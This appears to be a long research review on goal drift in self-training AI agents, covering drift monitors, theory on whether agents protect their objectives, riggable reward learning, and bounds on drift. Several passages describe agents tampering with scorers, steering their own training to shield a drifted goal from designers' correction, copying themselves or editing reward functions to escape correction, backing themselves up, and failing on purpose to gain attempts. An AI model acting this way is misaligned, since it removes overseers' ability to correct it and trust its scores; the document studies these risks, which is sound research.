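The researchers learned the index's weights from people's judgments of drift on a small set of tasks, and those judgments serve as an outside check. They then ran Qwen3-8B for up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, below their alarm threshold of 0.44.

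Despite its name, the index measures changes in text. Like KL divergence, it can rise whether the model gets better or worse. A low score doesn't show that the goal is intact, because a model could give the same answers in pursuit of a different goal.

SAHOO's separate checks for specific kinds of failure are more informative because they can reveal harmful behaviour that an average quality score misses. On the truthfulness tasks, quality rose by 3.8%, but the checks recorded 170 violations, including 91 fabrications. The checks still don't identify the agent's goal. The results also warrant caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

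Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. A classifier looks for unresolved risks, such as sensitive information the agent plans to disclose, and GPT-5.6 Sol checks the cases the classifier flags. On held-out examples from Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from revised instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, where the reasoning could look harmless while the saved program caused the failure. The monitor predicts unsafe outputs but doesn't distinguish a mistaken agent from one with a different goal.

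In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) include trustworthiness among three aims for agents that train on their own tasks. They warn that self-training could reinforce unsafe reasoning, and cite the same sentence from Absolute Zero as their example. Their experiments measure the variety of generated tasks, accuracy in mathematics, and whether judges prefer an answer for its length, formatting or tone. Written scoring criteria made the judges more accurate, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy on these comparisons from 0.36 to 0.75. None of the experiments tests what an agent pursues when two goals conflict.

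The proposed safeguards also mostly concern the quality of answers and scores. One compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, which requires an answer key. Another rescores random samples and withholds a batch from training if the new scores differ too much from the old ones. This could catch tampering or a sudden change in the scorer. But if the agent retrains the judge that does the rescoring, the judge's standard could change gradually and still pass every check.

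## Whether an agent would protect its own objective

Monitors look for drift from outside the agent, but a capable agent might also resist drift itself, because changing its objective would usually make it worse at achieving that objective. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected this resistance in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted it. For example, if an agent whose objective is to win chess games could change that objective to collecting stamps, it would then win fewer games. That outcome is worse by its current objective, so the agent doesn't make the change.

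### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that the argument works for only one of three kinds of agent. Each agent has a utility function u, which rates every step of its history between 0 and 1. At step t, it chooses an action in the world and also chooses which utility function to have next. The agents differ in how they value these choices:

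- hedonistic: E_same[u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + γ²u_{t+3} + …]
- ignorant: E_same[u_t + γu_t + γ²u_t + …]
- realistic: E_changed[u_t + γu_t + γ²u_t + …]

Each term covers one step, in order. The hedonistic agent rates each step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two use their present one throughout. E_same averages over futures in which the present policy keeps choosing the actions, and E_changed averages over futures in which the actions come from the policy the modification would produce.

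In an example from the paper, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For illustration, suppose playing properly earns 0.6 per step and γ is 0.9. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well, and its play would earn only 0.1 per step under the original function.

| Agent | Value of keeping u | Value of changing u | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
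| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 for all the careless play that follows. The ignorant agent doesn't notice that its play would get worse, so it could damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will also be optimal under its original utility function in the situations it reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements. The later proof drops that condition. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent's good performance follows almost directly from its definition. The theorem therefore describes a design that would be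 stable, but gives little reason to expect training to produce it.

An agent that scores itself could easily be closer to the hedonistic type. If its return covers several rounds of training, the later scores come from a later version of the scorer, so changing the scorer to give higher scores raises the return. A realistic agent wouldn't make that change, but it might still cheat in other ways. For example, the realistic chess agent would keep its utility function but could still tamper with the program that reports who won.

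The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then the goal is no longer its own, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. This is a claim about what counts as irrational, and it doesn't predict what an agent will do. A realistic agent compares its options while it still has its old utility function, so it would reject a change to its goals even if accepting the change were rational.

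### Why training may bypass the argument

The theorem covers only changes that the agent chooses, so it doesn't cover drift through ordinary training, where the update rule changes the parameters after every batch whether or not the agent would have agreed. Everitt and colleagues don't count this kind of learning as self-modification. In their framework, a Q-learning agent follows a single policy throughout, which maps its whole history to an action, even though its response to a given state changes as it learns.

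Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, provide a model that fits imposed changes better. The next policy is

π_{t+1} = C(π_t, s_t, a_t)

where C stands for whatever the surroundings do to the agent, given its state and action. One version of the agent takes C into account when it plans, and another assumes that its policy will stay the same. If C is the training update, even the first version has no veto. It can only choose actions that lead to a smaller or more welcome change. With GRPO, for instance, it could prevent an update by giving the same answer in all its attempts at a problem.

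To protect its objective deliberately, the agent would have to foresee what each update will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows the consequences of every modification, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The assumption is especially strong for a neural network, since Ding could not reliably predict which runs would collapse even from measurements of a small Transformer.

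An agent with good foresight might still accept some risk of drift, because preserving its goal is only one of the things that help it achieve that goal. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks and expects further training to raise this to 80%, with a 10% chance that the training instead changes its goal so much that it succeeds at none. The expected success rate with training is 72%, which is higher than 60%, so a realistic agent would choose the training.

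Another assumption is that a modification affects what the agent will observe only through the agent's actions. This fails when the agent observes its own scores, because changing its parameters also changes the scorer.

Finally, the agent's objective may give it no reason to protect the scorer. If the objective is to produce correct answers in the long run, an accurate scorer is useful. If it is to get a high score from whatever scorer the agent has, a more lenient scorer is better. If it is only to finish the present problem, later changes to the scorer don't matter. Most of the self-training loops described so far reward each attempt separately, which gives a model little direct reason to take later rounds into account.

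### When an agent can influence what it learns to value

A realistic agent also has a reason to stop learning its objective. If new evidence will change its utility function, it would do better by its present function to become an agent that no longer learns. An agent built to judge its actions by the objective it will eventually learn doesn't have this reason to stop, but it can have a reason to influence which objective it learns.

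*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this with the example of a child choosing a career. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and adopts the career that parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is harder and earns 1 under the doctor reward function.

Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother then earns 10 and asking the father earns 1, so the child asks the mother. Now add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career is right:

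| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function learned | Banker | Doctor |
| Reward under the learned function | 9 | 1 |
| Reward if banker is right | 9 | 10 |
| Reward if doctor is right | 0 | 1 |

The child still asks its mother, because 9 is more than 1, even though it would have been better off asking its father whichever career is right. It accepts a guaranteed loss of reward to be judged by an easier standard.

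Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it will learn on average. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If R is a possible reward function, h the agent's history and μ a possible environment, then

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

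where the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's history changes its beliefs about which environment it is in, but it has no control over which R goes with each environment.

The child's beliefs about its parents determine which kind of process it faces. If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour, asking either one only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the child expects 5.5 whichever one it asks. Its choice of parent can't change that average, so the process is unriggable, but the choice still decides the outcome whenever the two disagree.

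An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being chosen, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

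Agents can learn such behaviour by trial and error. Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid containing the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent learned to avoid asking. As long as it asked neither parent, each reward function counted for half, so it went straight for the money and scored ½ · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor function alone, this scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

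A majority vote or a retrained judge is riggable in this sense because the model's own behaviour helps determine what later counts as a good answer. But an agent gains from rigging only if it still collects reward after the standard has changed. In the grid experiment, the agent learned its reward function and collected the reward in the same episode. A language model whose parameters change between batches gets no extra reward on the present attempt for shifting a later vote. Sharpening and shared parameters could have made the models collapse onto a single answer without any incentive to rig the vote or judge.

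The paper's remedy is a counterfactual standard, such as what the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent may still ask or try to influence her, but that can't change what she would have said under that policy. Scoring a model against the starting model's stored majority answers has a similar effect, because the model in training can't alter them.

A standard that the agent cannot influence can still be wrong, and so can stored answers. Such a standard also leaves less room for correction. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would need to settle a great deal in advance to avoid this.

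### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

The agents in these proofs maximise a stated function by definition, but a trained neural network might not. In a policy-gradient method, reward affects the network's updates only through the multiplier M, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or make plans to get it. Some alignment researchers conclude that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming the agent's objective.

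Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Later, the robot works out that it could press the button itself. If it now cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and the rooms would stay dirty. Similarly, a person who understands how an addictive drug works may decide never to try it.

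Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. A capable agent wouldn't explore like that, since some actions would destroy it. If there is a button that gives the agent reward and the agent never presses it, training won't strengthen the tendency to press it.

On this view, an agent could come to want reward, but this is one of several possible results. If the agent already chooses some actions by thinking about reward, and those actions succeed, training strengthens that way of thinking. The argument applies mainly to policy-gradient methods, because in Q-learning an estimate of future reward directly controls what the agent does.

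Critics reply that training selects for reward-seeking even if the agent doesn't seek reward at first. An agent that understands its situation and chooses the actions that will be rewarded will outscore one that chooses the actions that complete the task, wherever the two differ. Unless reward and task completion match almost perfectly during training, gradient descent should gradually favour the reward-seeking agent. Other critics accept the distinction between what a training algorithm optimises and what the trained policy pursues, but think it is already well known and changes few conclusions about risk.

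The selection argument is stronger when an agent scores itself, because its scores and the correct answers can diverge on a large share of problems. But training selects behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. The model that learned to answer "1" to everything could do so without reasoning about reward. An agent that faces many kinds of tasks, each with a different way to raise the score, is more worrying, because a general habit of working out what the scorer rewards could then do better than many separate tricks.

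If the robot's position is possible, an agent could protect its goal against its own reward. That would be reassuring if the reward had drifted and the goal hadn't, but training might equally have given the robot the wrong goal before it understood the button.

### Agents that keep learning while they act

In the book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn mainly from their own experience. A neural network would compute the reward from measurements of the world, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for a user who wants to get fitter. The user's feedback would adjust the network over time and correct any misalignment.

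One criticism of the proposal is that feedback helps only if some available combination of measurements is safe to maximise. For example, a powerful agent might raise all the fitness measurements by forcing the user to exercise. Giving more weight to sleep and less to steps would only change what the agent forces the user to do.

Another criticism is that an agent planning ahead judges a new plan by its value estimate, because the reward arrives only after it has acted. Continuous learning then corrects most mistakes, since every unfamiliar action becomes part of the agent's experience. But it can't undo an irreversible action or correct the estimate for something the agent won't try.

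Suppose an agent values a drug-like experience at −5, but the true reward is 10. If it always picks the option with the highest estimate, and another option is valued above −5, it never tries the drug and the estimate stays at −5. If it tried the drug anyway, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no later rewards, the estimate would rise to −3.5 after one try and to about 0.16 after four, and the agent might then keep taking the drug. Whether it reaches that point depends on its estimate before the first try.

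The same mechanism lets an agent defend its current values. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their future rewards match what they value now. This is sensible from the person's point of view. An artificial agent that did the equivalent would edit its reward function, or copy itself to another computer, before the next reward could change its values, and its designers would then be too late to correct it.

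This stability might depend on the agent being only moderately intelligent. An agent that cares about a reward button may learn that a wire connects the button to its training signal, and start caring about the wire. Learning this doesn't by itself make the agent want to short-circuit the wire, because it would still judge that plan by its existing values. But those values must already distinguish the button from the wire, and it is unclear how designers could ensure that they do.

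All of this assumes that external rewards keep arriving. An agent that fills in missing rewards with its own predictions no longer tests its values against actual outcomes, so it doesn't need to defend them.

### Choosing tasks that leave a goal alone

An agent that writes its own tasks can protect a goal by choosing what it trains on, which is less noticeable than editing its code. Suppose a coding agent has come to value finishing quickly, while its designers want accurate programs, and a reliable interpreter scores its work. Training on tasks where the quick method gives wrong results would push the agent towards accuracy. But if the agent writes only tasks where the quick method is also accurate, it earns full marks and training doesn't push it away from its goal.

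If the scorer is a judge that learns from the agent's work, the agent's choice of tasks may also change how the judge scores. For example, some tasks may train it to favour long answers and others short ones. An agent that evaluates the future by its present objective would choose tasks that keep the judge as it is, which could prevent drift. An agent that evaluates the future by its eventual score would choose tasks that train the judge to apply an easier standard, which could speed up drift.

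Deliberate steering of this kind faces several obstacles. The agent would have to predict how each task will change its parameters and give weight to effects beyond the current batch. If the task generator and the solver are separate models, the generator would also need some reason to preserve the solver's goal.

The generator's reward also discourages this strategy. Absolute Zero and R-Zero reward the generator for tasks that the solver sometimes fails, so a generator that avoided difficult tasks would get less reward, and training would push it to stop avoiding them. The strategy would last only if it reduced the reward by almost nothing. That might be possible if the agent wrote tasks that were hard for unrelated reasons, such as needing an algorithm it hadn't learned yet. It would then become more capable while its goal stayed the same.

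This argument applies whether the goal is good or bad. An agent that wanted accurate answers could choose its tasks to avoid the drift that self-scoring would otherwise cause. An agent that wanted to finish quickly, or to agree with its own copies, could protect that goal just as firmly, and would have a reason to avoid any outside tasks that might correct it. Everitt and colleagues similarly expect their realistic agent to resist its designers' attempts to repair a badly specified utility function.

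Which objective the agent protects therefore depends largely on when it becomes able to steer its training. If this happens before self-scoring has changed its goal, the agent might keep something close to the original objective. If the goal has already drifted, the agent would protect the drifted version, and anyone who started measuring then would find a stable agent.

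## Conditions under which the drift stays bounded

An agent that protects its objective may be protecting one that has already drifted, so designers also need limits that work without the agent's cooperation. Most proposed limits depend on an outside check, and how strong that check must be depends on how quickly training amplifies the errors it corrects.

### How strong an outside check has to be

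A toy recursion makes the condition exact. It is an original illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result. If e_k is the scorer's error after k rounds of training, then

e_{k+1} = (1 − α)(1 + g) · e_k + ε

In each round, training amplifies the old error by a fraction g, the outside check removes a fraction α of the result, and the round adds fresh error ε. With g = 0.1 and no error at the start, the error grows like this:

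| Strength of the check (α) | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6ε | 15.9ε | about 138,000ε | None |
| 0.1 | 3.9ε | 9.6ε | 63ε | 100ε |
| 0.2 | 3.3ε | 6.0ε | 8.3ε | 8.3ε |

The error stays bounded only if α is greater than g/(1 + g), which is about 0.091 here. A check with α = 0.1 barely meets this condition, and if g rises to 0.12, perhaps because the agent gets better at finding the scorer's mistakes, the error grows without limit again. The three cases are hard to tell apart after four rounds, which is about as long as the self-rewarding experiments ran.

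Less frequent checks must be stronger. To keep the drift bounded, a check every tenth round must remove more than 61% of the accumulated error, compared with just over 9% for a check every round.

In real training, g varies. In Ding's model, for example, a shift shared by all problems grows only while enough of them are undecided. Drift is easier to bound in a corridor whose exits keep their recorded values, because averaging doesn't amplify errors and the exit values correct the estimates in every sweep.

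A bounded error can still be large. Suppose a judge learns its preferred answer length from a mix of human answers, which average 100 words, and the agent's top-scoring answers, which are 20% longer than the length the judge previously preferred. If half the answers are human, the preferred length settles at 125 words. If a fifth are human, it settles at 500. If a sixth or fewer are human, it grows without limit.

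### Keeping real data in training

If a model trains repeatedly on its own output, rare outputs disappear and variety shrinks. Researchers call this model collapse. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) attributes the finding to Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and reviews the conditions that prevent collapse.

Rare outputs can disappear by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual proof method. A sample of 100 solutions has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the next model copies the frequencies in a sample with none, it will never use the method, and neither will any later model that trains only on its output.

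One remedy is to keep the old data when adding new data. Sengupta reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the error then has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. To see why, suppose a model estimates an average from n real measurements, generates n new ones around its estimate, and repeats. If it trains only on the newest batch, the sampling errors add up, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first estimate. If it pools all the batches, the kth batch has a weight of only 1/k when it is added. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first estimate, and this sum never exceeds 1.65.

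Another remedy is to make a fixed share α of every round's data real. Sengupta quotes a theorem by Fu and colleagues (2025) that limits the total shift after t rounds to a constant times

d(n) · [1 − (1 − α)^t] / α

where d(n) is a distance between distributions that depends on the sample size n. This has the same form as the toy recursion with g = 0. The factor that multiplies d(n) approaches 10 if 10% of the data is real, and 100 if 1% is. With no real data, it grows by 1 every round.

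Self-training loops usually also select outputs by score, which can push every round in the same direction. Suppose selection raises the average of each new batch by s. In the pooling example, the estimate rises by s/2 + s/3 + s/4 + …, which is 4.2s after 100 rounds and 8.8s after 10,000, and grows without limit. With a fixed 10% of real data, the rise never exceeds 9s. Pooling produces less drift for roughly the first 12,000 rounds, but only the fixed share keeps it bounded.

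Real data also has to be relevant to whatever might drift. For example, old human text can keep an agent's writing varied while its judge learns to score wrong answers above right ones. Sengupta points out that Fu and colleagues' bound doesn't cover drift in a reward model.

A more general theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020), which Sengupta also reviews, covers models whose deployment changes the data they later train on. Repeated retraining converges when s is less than γ/β, where s is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss function, and β is its smoothness constant. A 2023 paper by Mandal and colleagues extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where strong enough regularisation makes repeated retraining converge.

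The model converges to a stable point, where retraining on the data it generates doesn't change it. That point can be far from the original objective. In the answer-length example, the judge that prefers 500 words is stable. A model that answers "1" to every problem and trains on its own majority votes is also stable.

### Scorers that make mistakes

A scorer doesn't have to be perfect for training to head in the right direction. Rad and colleagues (2026) analyse noisy verifiers using Youden's index, J = a − b, where a and b are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For a problem with one right and one wrong answer, the average REINFORCE update to the log-odds of the right answer, leaving out the learning rate, is

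p(1 − p) · J

where p is the model's current probability of answering correctly. For the judge in the earlier example, which accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. The model's log-odds then move half as fast as they would with a perfect verifier, but in the same direction. If J is negative, training favours the wrong answer.

Majority voting fits the same formula. Setting J = 2p − 1 gives Ding's average update for three attempts, and J is negative whenever the model is wrong more than half the time.

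Freezing the scorer stops its standard from changing but doesn't fix J, because J also depends on which mistakes the model makes. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% contain obvious errors and 20% contain subtle ones. A frozen judge accepts 90% of the right answers, none of the obvious errors and all of the subtle ones. J starts at 0.57. If each round trains the model to reproduce the answers that the judge accepted, this happens:

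| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40% | 64% | 41% | 20% | 1% |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

The first round removes the obvious errors. After that, every remaining wrong answer passes and 10% of the right ones fail, so J is −0.1 and the wrong answers take over. The judge's ranking never changes, so the objective the loop rewards doesn't drift. But that ranking was slightly wrong from the start, and longer training exposes its errors. A frozen judge therefore needs either a limit on training or fresh outside labels for the errors it misses.

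### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty can stop that decline if it is always measured against the original model. In the same example, the best policy gives the right answer 57% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.3, 21% with a weight of 0.05, and less than 0.01% with a weight of 0.01. A strong penalty preserves much of the early gain, but it also prevents improvements that require moving further from the original model.

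A change in behavior can be very harmful even if its KL divergence is small. In the earlier example, raising an answer's probability from 60% to 95% gave a divergence of about 0.33. Raising the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred gives only 0.08. A limit that allows useful learning can therefore also allow a disastrous action to become 10,000 times more likely.

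A KL penalty can also fail to limit drift when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than they would be under, say, a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues (2024) study this case. Suppose the original model has a 1/t² chance of producing an output that the scorer overrates by more than t points. If training moves 0.1% of the probability to outputs overrated by more than a million points, which originally had a total probability of one in a trillion, the average error rises by at least 1,000 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02, so the penalty hardly discourages the change, even though the outputs needn't be any better.

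If the errors had instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could have raised the average error by at most √(2 · KL), or 0.2. Sengupta cites a similar finding from a 2023 study led by a different Gao, in which the gap between a learned reward and the true one grew with the square root of the divergence.

Majority-vote scores can't have heavy-tailed errors because they lie between 0 and 1. A sum of step scores has no upper limit unless designers limit the number of steps. For one padded mathematics solution, the sum reached 146. Capping the scores removes the heavy tail, but a rare disaster can still become more likely.

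### Testing each change before accepting it

Designers can test each new version of a model and reject it if it fails, instead of limiting how far the model moves. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) requires proof that a change to the agent's own code is an improvement. His later PowerPlay framework is more practical and searches for a change that solves a new problem while keeping every earlier problem solved.

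A test that requires each update to keep solving a set of old problems prevents forgetting only on those problems. Absolute Zero's models got better at code but refused fewer harmful requests, and a test made entirely of coding problems could have accepted every update. If the test counts a problem as solved when the model's answer matches the majority vote of its own answers, a model that answers "1" to everything also passes.

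Retesting every old problem also takes more compute as the collection grows. An agent that adds one problem at a time and rechecks the whole collection each time will have run 500,500 checks by the time it reaches 1,000 problems. Testing a random sample takes less compute but can miss damage that affects only a few old problems.

An agent that keeps testing itself is also likely to accept some useless changes by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% error rate on changes that do nothing, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Repeatedly checking a single test until the result looks favourable also makes a false acceptance more likely. An anytime-valid test avoids this by keeping a running score that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow if the change is useless. For a useless change, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the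 agent checks.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu and colleagues, 2025), as Sengupta describes it, applies this kind of test to self-modification. It divides one error budget among all future changes, giving the kth test a share proportional to 1/(k · log²(k + 1)). These shares add up to a finite total, so the chance of ever accepting a bad change stays within the budget. But the tenth test gets less than 1% of the first test's share, so later changes need much stronger evidence.

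Sengupta's own proposal, from July 2026, builds on this. The agent's language model stays frozen. The agent changes only how often it uses each of a set of short strategy instructions, and the prompts, tools and memory around the model. Before an edit to those surroundings takes effect, the current and edited agents attempt the same tasks. The rule accepts the edit if

L − s · W ≥ −τ

Here L is an anytime-valid lower bound on the improvement in reward, W is the distance between the two agents' reward distributions, s is an estimate of how strongly an edit changes the conditions of its own test, and τ is a small tolerance. Each decision produces a certificate that records the result and the error budget used.

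The rule compares each edit with the version just before it, so small losses can add up. If τ is 0.01 and 50 successive edits each lower the average reward by 0.005, the rule could correctly accept them all while the reward falls by 0.25. Comparing every edit with the original version as well would prevent this.

Another of Sengupta's tests guards against forgetting by rerunning a set of old tasks. Its bound on the average loss of reward includes a margin for uncertainty of

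√([KL + log(2√t/δ)] / 2m)

where t is the round, δ the allowed error rate and m the number of old tasks. The KL term measures how far the agent's settings have moved from a fixed starting distribution. Even if that term is zero and the agent has forgotten nothing, the margin at round 100 with δ = 0.05 is 0.39 for 20 tasks, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 tasks it falls to 0.05. A useful certificate therefore requires many old tasks whose scores the designers still trust.

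The proposal contains no new theorem. Its components have published guarantees, but those guarantees rely on assumptions such as a fixed stream of tasks or a starting distribution chosen without seeing the data. These assumptions break when the agent generates its own tasks and edits. Sengupta conjectures that the guarantees still hold in that case. The tests may still work without those assumptions, but nobody has proved that they will.

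The experiments don't settle whether the drift stays bounded either. On 52 software-repair tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run. Sengupta omitted the test for edits from these runs because it took too long, and no run changed the language model's weights.

The certificates also depend on the reward they measure. If an internal scorer supplied that reward, an agent could collect valid certificates for getting steadily better at the wrong thing. A separate safeguard pulls the agent's learned preferences towards a fixed reference, which should come from real human preferences. No such data was available for the software runs, so the reference treated every strategy as equally good. Sengupta acknowledges that this limits drift away from neutrality rather than drift away from what people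 want.

### Survival as the outside check

An environment can also correct internal scorers by eliminating the agents they mislead. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated agents live among plants they can eat and carnivores that hunt them. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses where to move, and the evaluation network rates the current situation. The agent becomes more likely to repeat a move if the rating rises afterward, and less likely if it falls.

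Learning changes only the action network. The evaluation network stays fixed throughout the agent's life and passes to its offspring with occasional mutations. An agent that inherits a high rating for carnivores learns to approach them and will probably die before it can pass that rating on.

Some fixed point of this kind is unavoidable. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an evaluator that learns needs another evaluator to guide its learning, so at least one must have a source other than learning. In their simulations, that source is evolution.

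Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together did better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. When they ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, it eventually died out, so a population that survives a long test can still fail later.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and ran 4,000 trials of each version, with a limit of 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that use short lists of weighted rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before the population died out or the trial ended:

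| Version | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 | – |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Combining learning with evolution again did best, but most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from evolved evaluators. Neural agents that learned without inheriting anything outlasted those with fixed weights by 109 steps, and adding evolution increased survival by only another 61 steps. Evaluators that selection has never shaped should often reinforce bad behavior, so it is unclear why learning from them helped. The time limit also makes these trials too short to show how evaluation networks change over many generations.

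Selection can stop correcting an evaluator even while the population is doing well, because it acts on the evaluation network only through the behaviour that network trains. In some of Batali and Grundy's simulations, behaviour that agents once had to learn became increasingly innate. An agent born avoiding carnivores depends less on a good evaluator, so harmful mutations in the evaluation network reduce its fitness less and can accumulate. If the world then changes and its descendants have to learn again, they may learn the wrong behaviour.

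Selection doesn't necessarily favour accurate evaluators. Batali and Grundy found that evolved evaluators could be fairly accurate but had systematic distortions, some of which helped the agents behave well. Their agents had a harder task than Ackley and Littman's, whose evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy directly as inputs. An evaluator that had to judge something less visible, such as whether a proof is correct, would probably be harder to evolve.

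*Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) describes a similar system as learning without external reward. Its agents learn from an inherited module that their own learning can't change, and combining evolution with self-teaching again beat either alone. But the simulation chooses parents by how much food they have eaten, which is an external reward that arrives once per lifetime.

### When survival replaces the objective

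Selection preserves whatever helps agents survive and reproduce, which may not be what their designers wanted. In Bailey (2024), a simulated population updated its own rewards as conditions changed, and the agents gave up a behaviour that was initially rewarding but turned out to be harmful. This is a success if the designers wanted the population to survive, but if they wanted the behaviour itself, the population has abandoned its objective.

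In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) note that evolution slowly aligns an agent's inner reward with reproductive success, but the behaviour that leads to success changes as other agents evolve, so the inner reward has no clear point at which to settle. They solve this by defining a fixed reward for survival and reproduction from outside the agents, which they say is possible only in a simulation.

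In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) applied selection to a language model. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct explored simulated computer networks and wrote code to free up storage space, which an agent could use to back itself up. If an attempt gained space, its record became training data for the next version. The researchers repeated this until each copy had reached its thirteenth version.

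After five versions, the three lines began to use different training data. The table gives the average space gained per run in separate tests, in gigabytes:

| Training data from version 6 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 9 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 5.2 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| The last three rounds | 5.7 | 10.3 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| The three best earlier rounds | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.1 | 9.5 |

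The line that trained on its best earlier rounds lost half its performance between versions 9 and 13, even though every success in its training data had gained real space. An outside check on each example was not enough to keep training stable. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that strategies from different periods didn't work well together, but with only one line per method, the drop could also be due to chance. The lines already differed by a factor of almost two at version 5, when all three had used the same procedure.

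The researchers say their system makes proxy optimisation impossible because an agent that wastes its resources can't persist, but their set-up weakens that argument. When an agent made a network unusable, they generated a new one, so destroying its surroundings didn't threaten the agent's survival. Storage space is itself a proxy for survival. Survival also wasn't the only thing guiding the model. The system prompt told it to find and free space, and each round of training included 500 examples from an older human-written dataset.

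Two of the three lines of models also developed an unintended pattern of failing on the first attempt. The share of code that worked the first time eventually fell to zero, although a larger share of all code ran successfully than at the start. Dodgson and colleagues think the models were failing deliberately to get extra attempts at exploring. Their method of collecting data suggests a simpler explanation, which they don't test. A run that succeeds without errors adds three examples to the training set, while a run that first fails and then succeeds adds more, and every example gets the same credit. Training would then favour early failures even if they didn't help the models explore.

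Selection could preserve the original objective if agents survived only by achieving it. A company might, for example, delete every version of a coding assistant that fails a fixed set of accuracy tests. But those tests would be an external reward, applied less often than in ordinary training. If the company instead kept whichever version brought in the most subscribers, an assistant that flattered its users could outlast a more accurate one.
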